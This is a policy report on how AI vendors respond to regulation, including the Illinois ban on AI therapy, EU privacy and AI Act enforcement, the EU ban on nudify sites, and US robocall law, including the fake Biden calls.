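In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy with immediate effect. Only a licensed professional may offer therapy in the state. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

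The following month, the Associated Press looked at how vendors had responded. When people in Illinois downloaded Ash, a mental-health chatbot, the start-up behind it, Slingshot AI, showed them a message urging them to write to their legislators and complaining that the law had banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick, a competitor, stayed in Illinois but changed its website to call its product a chatbot for self-care instead of an empathetic AI counsellor. General chatbots such as ChatGPT carried on because their vendors don't sell them as therapy, even though many people use them that way.

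Slingshot AI's complaint has some merit, though the company had an interest in making it. Like other purpose bans, the law pushes out a company that openly sells therapy but hardly affects a general product that people can use for the same conversations. Someone in Chicago who lost access to Ash could immediately switch to ChatGPT.

Earkick's new wording is harder to judge. The law worked if the legislature wanted to stop companies from presenting software as a therapist, but changing a website's description did very little if the aim was to keep distressed people from relying on a chatbot.

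### Features that reached Europe late

Companies often blame EU law when they withhold an AI feature from Europe, and sometimes a regulator has intervened. Google planned to launch Bard, the chatbot it now calls Gemini, in the EU in June 2023. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's compliance with the GDPR, said it had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch until July, gave users more information and control, and agreed to report to the commission after three months.

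In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed, but it also held back its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate experience. The regulator welcomed the pause in training but had not asked Meta to withhold the assistant. When Meta launched a text-only version in Europe in March 2025, it said that the underlying model had not been trained on data from its EU users. The assistant could therefore run without that data, though perhaps less well than Meta wanted.

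In June 2024, Apple said it would not bring its Apple Intelligence features to Europe that year because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own. Apple said this requirement could force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the announcement a "stunning open declaration" that Apple was using AI to disable competition.

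The Act probably did affect Apple's decision, but it never prohibited the features. Its strictest duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple offered the features on Macs in the EU from late 2024. Apple brought them to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, with the law still in force. Apple also delayed the AirPods translation feature in the EU, from September to December 2025, citing the extra engineering that the Act required.

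The features arrived after the companies changed the product, finished the paperwork or became more comfortable with the risk. The EU did not have to repeal a law in any of these cases. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a delay was necessary, especially when the company is lobbying against the law it blames.

Face recognition on Nest cameras comes closer to being legally barred. Google offers it only in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The GDPR gives special protection to face data that a company uses to identify people, and usually requires their explicit consent. A passer-by who doesn't know about the camera can't give that consent. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2014 that a home camera filming a public street is not a purely household matter, so its owner has to follow data-protection law. Even so, Amazon launched its own face recognition feature, Familiar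 Faces, in Britain, where nearly the same rules apply and Google still does not offer its version.

### Licences that exclude whole regions

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot block them by suspending an account or checking an internet address, so some developers write geographic restrictions into the licence instead.

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. It released them elsewhere that September as part of Llama 3.2. The terms give no rights in these models to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. Meta used the same exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025. The exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product containing the model, so an American company may sell an app built on Llama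 4 to customers in Paris, even though a company based there may not build one.

The Chinese company Tencent wrote a broader exclusion for several of its Hunyuan models. Their licence does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and it forbids using the models or their output there. As written, it bars a designer in Seoul from using a video that someone in Singapore made with Tencent's model.

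These clauses do little to stop a download. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets developers refuse requests from European internet addresses, but anyone elsewhere can copy the files and repost them. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover the use and sue, and it has little reason to do so. Meta, for example, loses almost nothing when a student in Lisbon runs Llama 4 on a university computer. A large European company is more likely to comply, because its lawyers will read the terms and its customers may ask about them.

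The exclusion matters more for legal responsibility. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 say that if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company puts the model into a product for the European market anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. A start-up in Berlin that ignores the licence could then have to give the EU technical documentation for a model it did not train, including information about the training data that only the original developer has.

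## Leaving the market, moving abroad or ignoring the law

In 2023 OpenAI switched off its chatbot ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator, then restored it four weeks later with some changes. In 2025 a British company that ran a nudify site blocked visitors from Britain, and later asked the companies registry to strike it off.

### Four moves that look alike

People may say that a vendor has "relocated" when it has done any of four different things.

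| What the vendor does | Can people in the country still use the service? | Does the law still bind the vendor? | What the regulator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the service | Only by disguising where they are | Mainly for what it did before it left | Decide whether to punish past conduct |
| Moves its legal seat | Yes | Usually, if the law covers anyone who serves people there | Collect any fine in the new country |
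| Dissolves and reappears under another name | Yes, often at a new web address | Yes, but the old case names a company that no longer exists | Prove who runs the new service, or start again |
| Stays where it is and ignores the law | Yes | Yes, if the law reaches foreign vendors | Find assets, customers or intermediaries within reach |

Of these three responses, only leaving the market stops the banned use in the country. Laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act also apply to foreign vendors, so moving a company's headquarters abroad mainly makes them harder to enforce.

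### Withdrawal as a way of bargaining

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not properly informed people, and did not check whether users were children. The order concerned data, but a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user typed. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and refunded its Italian subscribers.

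On 11 April the Garante listed the conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

Some of the changes applied only in Italy, where returning users had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent, and new users had to give a date of birth. OpenAI also offered people across the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a switch that turned off their chat history and kept those chats out of training. The timing suggests a connection with Italy, but OpenAI may have planned the switch anyway.

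Italy was a small market for OpenAI at the time. When the Garante later fined it €15 million, the company said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue below €1 million. But regulators in other EU countries were also looking at ChatGPT, and they set up a joint task force in mid-April. Settling with the Garante could reassure them and avoid a long fight that might have led to more orders. The Garante was under pressure too, because Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had called its order disproportionate.

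Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, had received a similar order eight weeks before ChatGPT did. The Garante said that the app did not check ages, gave children sexually inappropriate replies and posed risks to emotionally fragile people. The service stopped in Italy. Within days, Luka also removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, which upset many paying customers. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The Italian order may have caused the worldwide removal, but the timing alone doesn't prove this, and Luka said that it had never meant the app for erotic talk.

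In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order against Replika on condition that Luka improve its privacy notice and age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for breaches that predated the order. It also found that the age checks, one of the main problems, were still inadequate.

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could still use the website. DeepSeek does not appear to have received a privacy fine.

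DeepSeek cooperated more with other regulators. In South Korea, it paused downloads of its app in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice, revised its privacy policy, and made the app available again in April. In Italy, it reached a deal with the competition regulator even though it had told another regulator that the country's law did not apply to it. The competition regulator closed a consumer-protection case around the turn of 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers.

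DeepSeek probably had less to gain than OpenAI from settling the privacy case. Its app was free, and it had published the weights of its main model, so other companies could offer that model to Italians whatever happened to the app.

### Moving the legal seat

The ChatGPT case shows how a company's location can affect which regulators it faces. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator, while a company without an EU office may face every national regulator separately. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so the Garante could act alone. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September, and an Irish subsidiary took over the service for European users in February 2024.

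The Garante issued its final decision in November 2024, after the change. Besides the fine, it ordered OpenAI to run a public awareness campaign. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order on 18 March 2026. It did so because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

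The court settled the whole case on a single jurisdictional point, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, which draws on an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. The court did not examine whether ChatGPT had complied with the GDPR. The Garante has removed its decision from its website, though Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the removal as temporary.

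If other courts follow this reasoning, a company under investigation in one EU country could end the case by opening an office in another before the decision. That would be much cheaper than leaving the market. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose Dublin for this reason, since many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. OpenAI is also still subject to the GDPR, and the Irish regulator can examine the same conduct. Luka had no European office when the Garante fined it, so it could not make the same argument.

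Cases of companies moving out of a regulator's reach are harder to document. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook switched many users outside Europe to contracts with its American company, but it did not move its headquarters and continued to serve Europeans from Ireland.

PimEyes, a search engine for faces, is a more obvious candidate. Two programmers started it in Poland in 2017. In July 2020 German journalists reported on its potential for stalking and surveillance, and the company moved its legal seat to the Seychelles that year. The privacy regulator of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in 2021. At the end of that year Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic, took over the business, which he ran through companies in Belize and Dubai.

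PimEyes may have made these moves to escape European regulators, or they may reflect a change of ownership; there is no public proof of the motive. The moves also did not clearly change which law applied, because PimEyes still offered its searches to people in the EU.

Few AI vendors, if any, can be shown to have moved their headquarters to escape a narrow ban. Such moves may be rare because they achieve little legally, or they may be more common than they appear because companies are unlikely to admit this motive.

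### Small operators in Britain and elsewhere

Itai Tech was the British company that asked to be removed from the register. It broke Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires sites that publish pornography to check that their visitors are adults, because it had no adequate checks. The Act did not forbid nudify tools.

The regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 9 May 2025, and Itai Tech blocked British internet addresses shortly afterwards. The company did not answer a formal request for information that Ofcom sent in June. According to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), it supplied the information only after Ofcom provisionally decided against it in September. On 20 November Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for not responding to the request. Ofcom took the early block into account when it set the larger fine (Ofcom,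 2025).

BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech had recently applied to leave the companies register. Under British law, creditors can object to such an application, and a court can restore a dissolved company to the register, usually within six years of its dissolution. Itai Tech also paid the penalty, which it would have had little reason to do if it planned to close and later resume business. Ofcom closed the case in January 2026 and said it would continue to monitor the service.

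Blocking UK IP addresses probably cost Itai Tech much less than building an age-check system would have. The block cut off visitors in the company's home country, but this law gave it no reason to stop serving anyone else.

Three nudify sites also withdrew from Australia in 2025 after an official warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). They had received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. In the United States, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, and by June 2025 ten were offline or no longer reachable from California. A city can apparently have some success against small operators, though the count does not show whether the same people opened new sites.

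A business that consists of little more than a website, a payment account and someone else's model can easily reappear. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company, accusing it of repeatedly evading ad review on Facebook and Instagram to promote nudify apps. Whenever Meta recognised and removed an advertisement, the company could submit another.

The American message board 4chan, which is not an AI vendor, has openly refused to obey Ofcom. Ofcom fined it £20,000 for not responding to requests for information. 4chan's lawyer told BBC News that 4chan did not intend to pay and accused Ofcom of overreach. 4chan also sued Ofcom in an American federal court. If a company does not pay, Ofcom can try to recover the money through the courts or ask a British court to make internet providers restrict access to the site. Unlike 4chan, Itai Tech was on the British register, which probably explains much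 of the difference in how they behaved.

### The first day of the EU's nudify ban

The EU's ban on nudify tools took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to far more operators than any of these cases involved. That day, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published an audit of the ten most-visited nudify sites. Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the think tank's research, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

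*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy. The tenth, which appeared to have gone offline, operated under Estonian law. The traffic-measurement company Similarweb estimated that the ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

The auditors also tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, to avoid exposing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began processing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seems to have been a checkbox or pop-up where users confirmed they had consent.

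The audit shows that the ban taking effect was not enough to make most of the leading sites leave the EU. It can't show how well the ban will work once authorities enforce it. Some countries had barely started to prepare for enforcement. *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* (Cavalli, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet named an authority, and that eleven other countries had named one only provisionally. Germany was further ahead. Its network regulator, which took on the role in the summer, had received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Köver writes.

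Italy gave the job to its national cybersecurity agency, although the Garante had more experience with such vendors. In October 2025 it had issued an urgent order against a nudify service and opened an inquiry into all such apps. Cavalli credits the Garante with stopping that service and objects that it now has only a limited role under the AI Act. The public part of the audit withholds the sites' names, so most readers cannot tell whether the service was among the nine still reachable from Italy.

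The picture test is also limited because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test picture did not exist, so the results were not themselves forbidden images. It is unlikely that the sites recognised the picture as artificial and would have refused a real one, but the test cannot rule that out. Mantzarlis therefore writes only that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent forbidden images. He suggests that for the ban to work, regulators need either a full view of how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test the sites with real pictures that people have donated.

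The Estonian site went offline, which is consistent with vendors obeying governments that can enforce laws against them. But it is a single site, and it may have done so for another reason.

The October figure predates the ban, so it is a baseline for later measurements. It counts visits, not people, and leaves out smaller sites. Ten leading sites received just over 10 million visits in October of the previous year, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The two lists may contain different sites, so the almost fourfold difference does not necessarily mean the trade grew that much. A second audit in mid-2027 would be more informative if it followed the same ten sites and looked for successors under new names.

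### Turning to Apple, Google and Meta

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms and search engines. It asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of spreading nudify apps and what they were doing to prevent it. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people get these apps. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

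The Commission has more leverage over Apple, Google and Meta, which have European offices and can't easily disappear, than over the operators of nudify sites. The Digital Services Act's strongest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, while nudify sites are usually small and often registered or hosted outside the EU, as Shultz and colleagues point out. The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely enforce that duty against anonymous or offshore operators.

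Facebook and Instagram have also helped the trade, intentionally or not, by carrying advertisements for nudify tools. In autumn 2025, Indicator found that at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools had run on the two platforms since 10 September. The 2026 audit found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites, and 81 members of the European Parliament have asked for an investigation into such advertising, Cavalli reports.

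The requests may have a limited effect on the ten audited sites, because people can open a website without an app store. Removing the sites from search results would make them harder to find, but regular users could still type in the address. The sites also depend on companies for less visible services. In the 2025 sample, five leading sites used Cloudflare, which helps websites load quickly and stay online, and six of the ten let people log in with a Google account. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on both companies in December 2026.

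At least two of the audited sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the sites ran their own copies, Alibaba could not cut them off, though a web host or payment firm still could.

### Who leaves, who bargains and who ignores the law

Vendors tend to bargain when they want to stay in the country and can meet the regulator's demands without giving up the product. OpenAI could add an age check and a form and still offer the same chatbot. A nudify site can concede much less, because the forbidden use is what it sells. Clearview AI was in a similar position when European regulators told it to delete its images of Europeans' faces.

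A small vendor that the regulator can reach is more likely to leave the market, especially if the country brings in less money than compliance would cost. Itai Tech could greatly reduce its dispute with Ofcom by blocking UK IP addresses. A vendor beyond the regulator's reach can ignore the law without blocking anyone.

Nudify sites have a financial incentive to ignore the EU's ban. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the trade was worth up to $36 million a year. If all the operators were small firms and each paid the maximum fine of 7% of turnover, the fines would total about $2.5 million.

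Leaving the EU would probably cost these sites more than the maximum fine. About one-sixth of visits to the ten largest came from the EU, so if revenue is proportional to visits, a site that withdrew would lose about 17% of its revenue every year. A site with low running costs might therefore stay even if it were certain to be fined the maximum once a year, and in practice it may never pay a fine.

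Repeated fines, the prosecution of an owner or action by intermediaries would change this calculation. If a payment firm cut a site off worldwide for one month, the site would lose about 8% of its yearly revenue, which is more than the largest fine a small operator could receive.

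## AI voice calls and control through the phone network

Robocallers have fewer ways around a ban than nudify sites, which stay online as long as one web host somewhere will serve them. Every call to an American phone has to pass through an American carrier, and regulators can reach the carrier's staff, customers and money. The United States has restricted automated calls since 1991 and applied the same rules to AI voices in 2024.

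### When an AI voice needs permission

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) when the typical nuisance call came from a machine that dialled numbers and played a tape. The Act does not ban these machines, but it restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" and requires the consent of the person called for most of them.

On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that "artificial" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) includes AI technology that resembles a human voice. Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* explains that this only clarified existing law. The FCC had asked for general comments on AI in November 2023 but had not followed the procedure for making a new rule. Kelley Drye's *FCC Declares TCPA Restrictions Apply to AI-Generated Calls* reports that the FCC also refused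 to exempt technology said to do the work of a live agent. A vendor therefore can't avoid the Act by building an agent that listens and answers.

The consent a caller needs depends on the message and the phone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) sets out.

| Call in an AI voice | To a mobile phone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | Prior consent, in writing under the FCC's rules | The same |
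| Political message, poll or reminder | Prior consent, which may be oral | No consent, within limits on how often |
| Emergency warning | No consent | No consent |

*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal under restrictions. The FCC (2024) had titled its press release "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal", and many news reports repeated the claim. Legally, the rule requires consent, so a dentist can still use an AI voice to remind patients who agreed to it. The caller has to identify itself, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out.

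People who receive an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. A campaign of 10,000 calls could therefore cost the solar-panel firm $5 million even if the FCC took no action.

### Looser rules for callers

The FCC's reading of the Act carries less weight than it did in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held 6–3, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that federal district courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation in TCPA lawsuits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists the AI ruling among the orders that defendants can now challenge.

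No court appears to have decided such a challenge yet, but two federal courts have rejected the FCC's requirement for written consent. On 26 February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that oral consent is enough for a sales call in an artificial or prerecorded voice, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*. A federal court in Maryland reached the same conclusion three weeks later. Perkins Coie's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* describes how the appeals court used a 1990 legal dictionary to work out what Congress meant by "express consent".

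That method probably supports the AI ruling, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in any ordinary sense. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) also says that companies still need consent. A harder case would be a call-centre worker whose software changes their accent as they speak, because a person is talking but the voice the listener hears is partly synthetic.

The FCC has eased some duties on callers. It postponed until 31 January 2027 a rule that would let one "stop" message end all of a company's automated calls and texts. It proposed separate rules for AI-generated calls in August 2024 but does not appear to have adopted them. A bill in Congress would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a person.

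The Club for Growth, a conservative group, proposed the largest change under discussion. It asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. They could call each person at most three times in 30 days and would have to let people opt out. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports that the group argues the waiver would treat mobiles like landlines, which such callers can already ring. The group also expects AI voices to help campaigns reach voters in more languages and to improve polls.

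Opponents worry about deception just before an election. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an AI agent could make false promises about a candidate during a conversation. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply but a consent rule is much easier to enforce because nobody has to prove that the message was false.

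The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), and there is no public sign that the FCC granted it before the November election. If the FCC does grant it, vendors could sell AI calling to American campaigns with far less paperwork.

### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

The FCC issued its AI ruling 18 days after the best-known AI robocall, which reached thousands of voters on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. A voice like President Joe Biden's told them to "save" their votes for the general election, and the caller ID falsely pointed to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

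Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls while working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Kramer allegedly hired Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana, to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that making it took less than 20 minutes. Kramer also hired Life Corporation, a Texas marketing firm, which sent the calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo told the FCC that it had transmitted 3,978 of the calls, according to CyberScoop.

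The FCC, the state's attorney general and telecoms trade groups traced the calls to Lingo within weeks. The FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal traffic and told other carriers they could block Lingo's calls if the company hadn't dealt with the problem within 48 hours. That threat is worse for a carrier than most fines, because its lawful customers would lose service too.

Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. That comes to about $250 a call. Lingo also agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

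Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024, and New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Swenson writes that he also faced civil damages under federal law.

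The cloned voice had little to do with these penalties. The FCC (2024) based Kramer's fine on spoofing, which means falsifying caller ID to deceive people, and Lingo's settlement concerned the rules for verifying caller ID. As Cooley notes, the false number was enough to make the calls illegal, so the FCC never had to decide whether the voice was illegal too. Even after the AI ruling, a caller with accurate caller ID could play a cloned Biden voice to landlines without breaking the TCPA's consent rule, because political calls to them don't need consent. State election law might still forbid it.

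ElevenLabs, the vendor of the cloning software, paid no fine in the FCC's case. Bloomberg reported within days that the company had suspended the account behind the recording, after a security firm linked the audio to its software. The FCC had no obvious claim against ElevenLabs, which had supplied the voice but had not chosen the number or placed the call.

### What the sellers of voices changed

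ElevenLabs also began to block clones of some politicians. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that ElevenLabs refused to imitate leading American and British politicians but would imitate prominent ones from the EU. The block depended on whose voice was being cloned, not on where the user lived, so it applied worldwide. ElevenLabs made the change because of an American scandal, although no American law required it.

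An AI call can require consent from both the person whose voice the software copies and the person who answers the phone. The TCPA protects only the person who answers. Vendors have mostly decided for themselves how to check that a speaker agreed to the copying, and their checks vary widely.

In March 2025 the testing organisation Consumer Reports examined voice-cloning products from six companies. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, let customers clone a voice from a recording after ticking a box to confirm they had the right to do so. Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. ElevenLabs had a stricter check for its most accurate clones, using software to compare the original recording with the speaker reading a text from the screen. Microsoft requires a recorded statement from the speaker and vets customers who want to build a custom voice. OpenAI went further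 when it announced its cloning tool, Voice Engine, in March 2024, giving access only to a small group of partners.

Requiring a spoken statement stops someone from cloning a politician's voice from a speech found online, but it doesn't protect the person who answers the phone. Vendors such as ElevenLabs, LiveKit and HighLevel mainly pass the duty to protect that person on to their customers.

A contract may not fully protect the vendor. Perkins Coie reports that the FCC treated Kramer as the person who initiated the calls even though he did not physically place them. The same broad reading could apply to a vendor whose agent dials the calls. This may explain why ElevenLabs makes customers reimburse it for fines.

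Besides using contracts, HighLevel has built limits on time and place into its software. It initially allowed AI calls during fewer hours than US federal law, which generally lets telemarketers call from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m.

Little evidence suggests that vendors have applied American call law worldwide. The strongest possible example is ElevenLabs' rule that proof of consent must be kept for five years. Since 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission has required telemarketers to keep such records for five years, and ElevenLabs may have copied the period into a contract that its customers elsewhere also sign. ElevenLabs' worldwide rule that people must be told they are talking to AI has no equivalent in the TCPA and more likely comes from European law or American state laws.

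### How carriers sign a call

A carrier can check who is calling, but it can't tell whether the person called gave consent. American carriers check callers with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which attaches a digital signature to each call. The FCC required the largest carriers to use it from June 2021 and extended the requirement to nearly all others by the end of 2023.

If the solar-panel firm calls a stranger, its carrier signs the call, adding the number and a grade for how much the carrier knows about the firm. The carriers in between pass the signature on unchanged. The stranger's carrier checks that nobody has altered it, then uses the grade to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

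The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) describes the three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means the carrier knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A C means only that the call entered the network through that carrier, which is typical of calls from abroad.

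The grade is only as reliable as the carrier that assigns it. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls an A, although the number belonged to someone else. An A also doesn't mean a call is lawful, because a firm can make unlawful sales calls from its own number. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system examines only routing data, so it can't show whether a caller will use AI once someone picks up.

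The signatures also don't cover every call, because they work only on internet-based networks and parts of the American phone system still use older equipment. In one industry study cited by the FCC, large carriers signed 86% of the traffic they exchanged with each other. But according to the Congressional Research Service, only about 45% of all calls carry a full signature.

In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers also show a verified name whenever they tell someone a number is probably genuine. In surveys it cited, 92% of people assumed unidentified calls were fraudulent, so honest callers might benefit too. The proposal, which the Federal Register (2025) published in December, would also require carriers to mark calls from abroad. The FCC asked whether to ban foreign callers from displaying American numbers.

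### Cutting off a carrier

When illegal calls get through, an industry group traces them to their source. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which company handed it over, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the carrier where the call began. Each carrier has 24 hours to answer. The carrier where the call began must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account.

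Since 2021, carriers have also had to register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how they prevent illegal calls. If the FCC removes a carrier, other carriers must refuse its traffic. Registration therefore works much like a licence, though the FCC largely relies on carriers' own certifications.

The FCC began using this power on a large scale in 2025. In December 2024 it had told 2,411 companies to correct their database entries or explain why they should stay. In early August 2025 it removed 185 companies that had each appeared in at least one trace of suspicious calls, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Also in August, attorneys general from 51 jurisdictions sent warnings to 37 carriers. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general were still suggesting improvements to the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall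 Database*.

Control over access to the phone network matters because fines often go unpaid. The FCC can't sue to collect its own penalties, so it has to refer cases to the Justice Department, which took up only two of the nine it received between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. The Justice Department did recover $9.9 million from an Idaho resident in 2024, but it suspended a $10 million penalty against a company that couldn't pay.

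Foreign calls usually enter the United States through *gateway providers*, U.S.-based carriers that accept traffic from abroad. The FCC can order a gateway to block particular calls. If the gateway refuses, the FCC can make the next carriers in line block everything it sends. Scammers abroad may never be tried in an American court, but their calls still have to pass through a gateway. The FCC concedes that many gateways carry unlawful calls because they make money from them.

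In 2026 the FCC tried to make that business less attractive. In March it asked for comments on fees or bonds to deter illegal calls from abroad (FCC, 2026). A bill in Congress would require some carriers to post up to $100,000 before they can register. By April the FCC was also working on stricter identity checks for carriers' customers, and the industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026). Mondaq's *FCC Targets Robocall Bad Actor Providers* describes another proposal, which would require carriers to vet the companies that hand them calls and let the FCC punish carriers that give a call too high a grade.

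A company can return under a new name after removal, just as a website's owner can after a takedown. A bond would discourage this because losing $100,000 each time would hurt a shell company far more than filling in another form. It would also burden small honest carriers, so the bill would exempt established companies.

Blocking can also stop legitimate calls. Some American businesses use call centres abroad, and a gateway may carry their calls alongside a scammer's. The FCC has called blocking "a serious and complicated action" for this reason.

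### Whether the calls fell

Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to figures the Congressional Research Service took from YouMail, which sells call-blocking software. YouMail counted about 55 billion in 2023, the last full year before the AI ruling. The April 2026 total was about 8% below the 2023 monthly average of roughly 4.6 billion.

This is weak evidence of success. Call volumes vary from month to month, and the count includes calls about school closures and pharmacy reminders. The Congressional Research Service notes that robocalls often fall when authorities stop a large scam or introduce a new defence, then rise again as callers find a way around it.

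The Federal Trade Commission reported in late 2024 that complaints about unwanted calls had dropped by more than half since 2021, but most of that decline came before the AI ruling. Caller-ID signatures may have helped, since spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls fell by about 11% between 2021 and 2022, soon after the large carriers adopted the signatures. The Congressional Research Service finds it hard to isolate their effect on the total.

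None of these figures separates AI voices from conventional recordings. Carriers can't tell the difference from routing data, and a person who hangs up after two seconds often can't either. AI calls could have multiplied since February 2024 without changing the total if older kinds of robocalls fell by the same amount.

Some callers may have switched to text messages. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, while carriers were installing a signature system that covers only calls. The figures don't show that the same people made the calls and sent the texts, but texts avoid most of the checks that now apply to calls.

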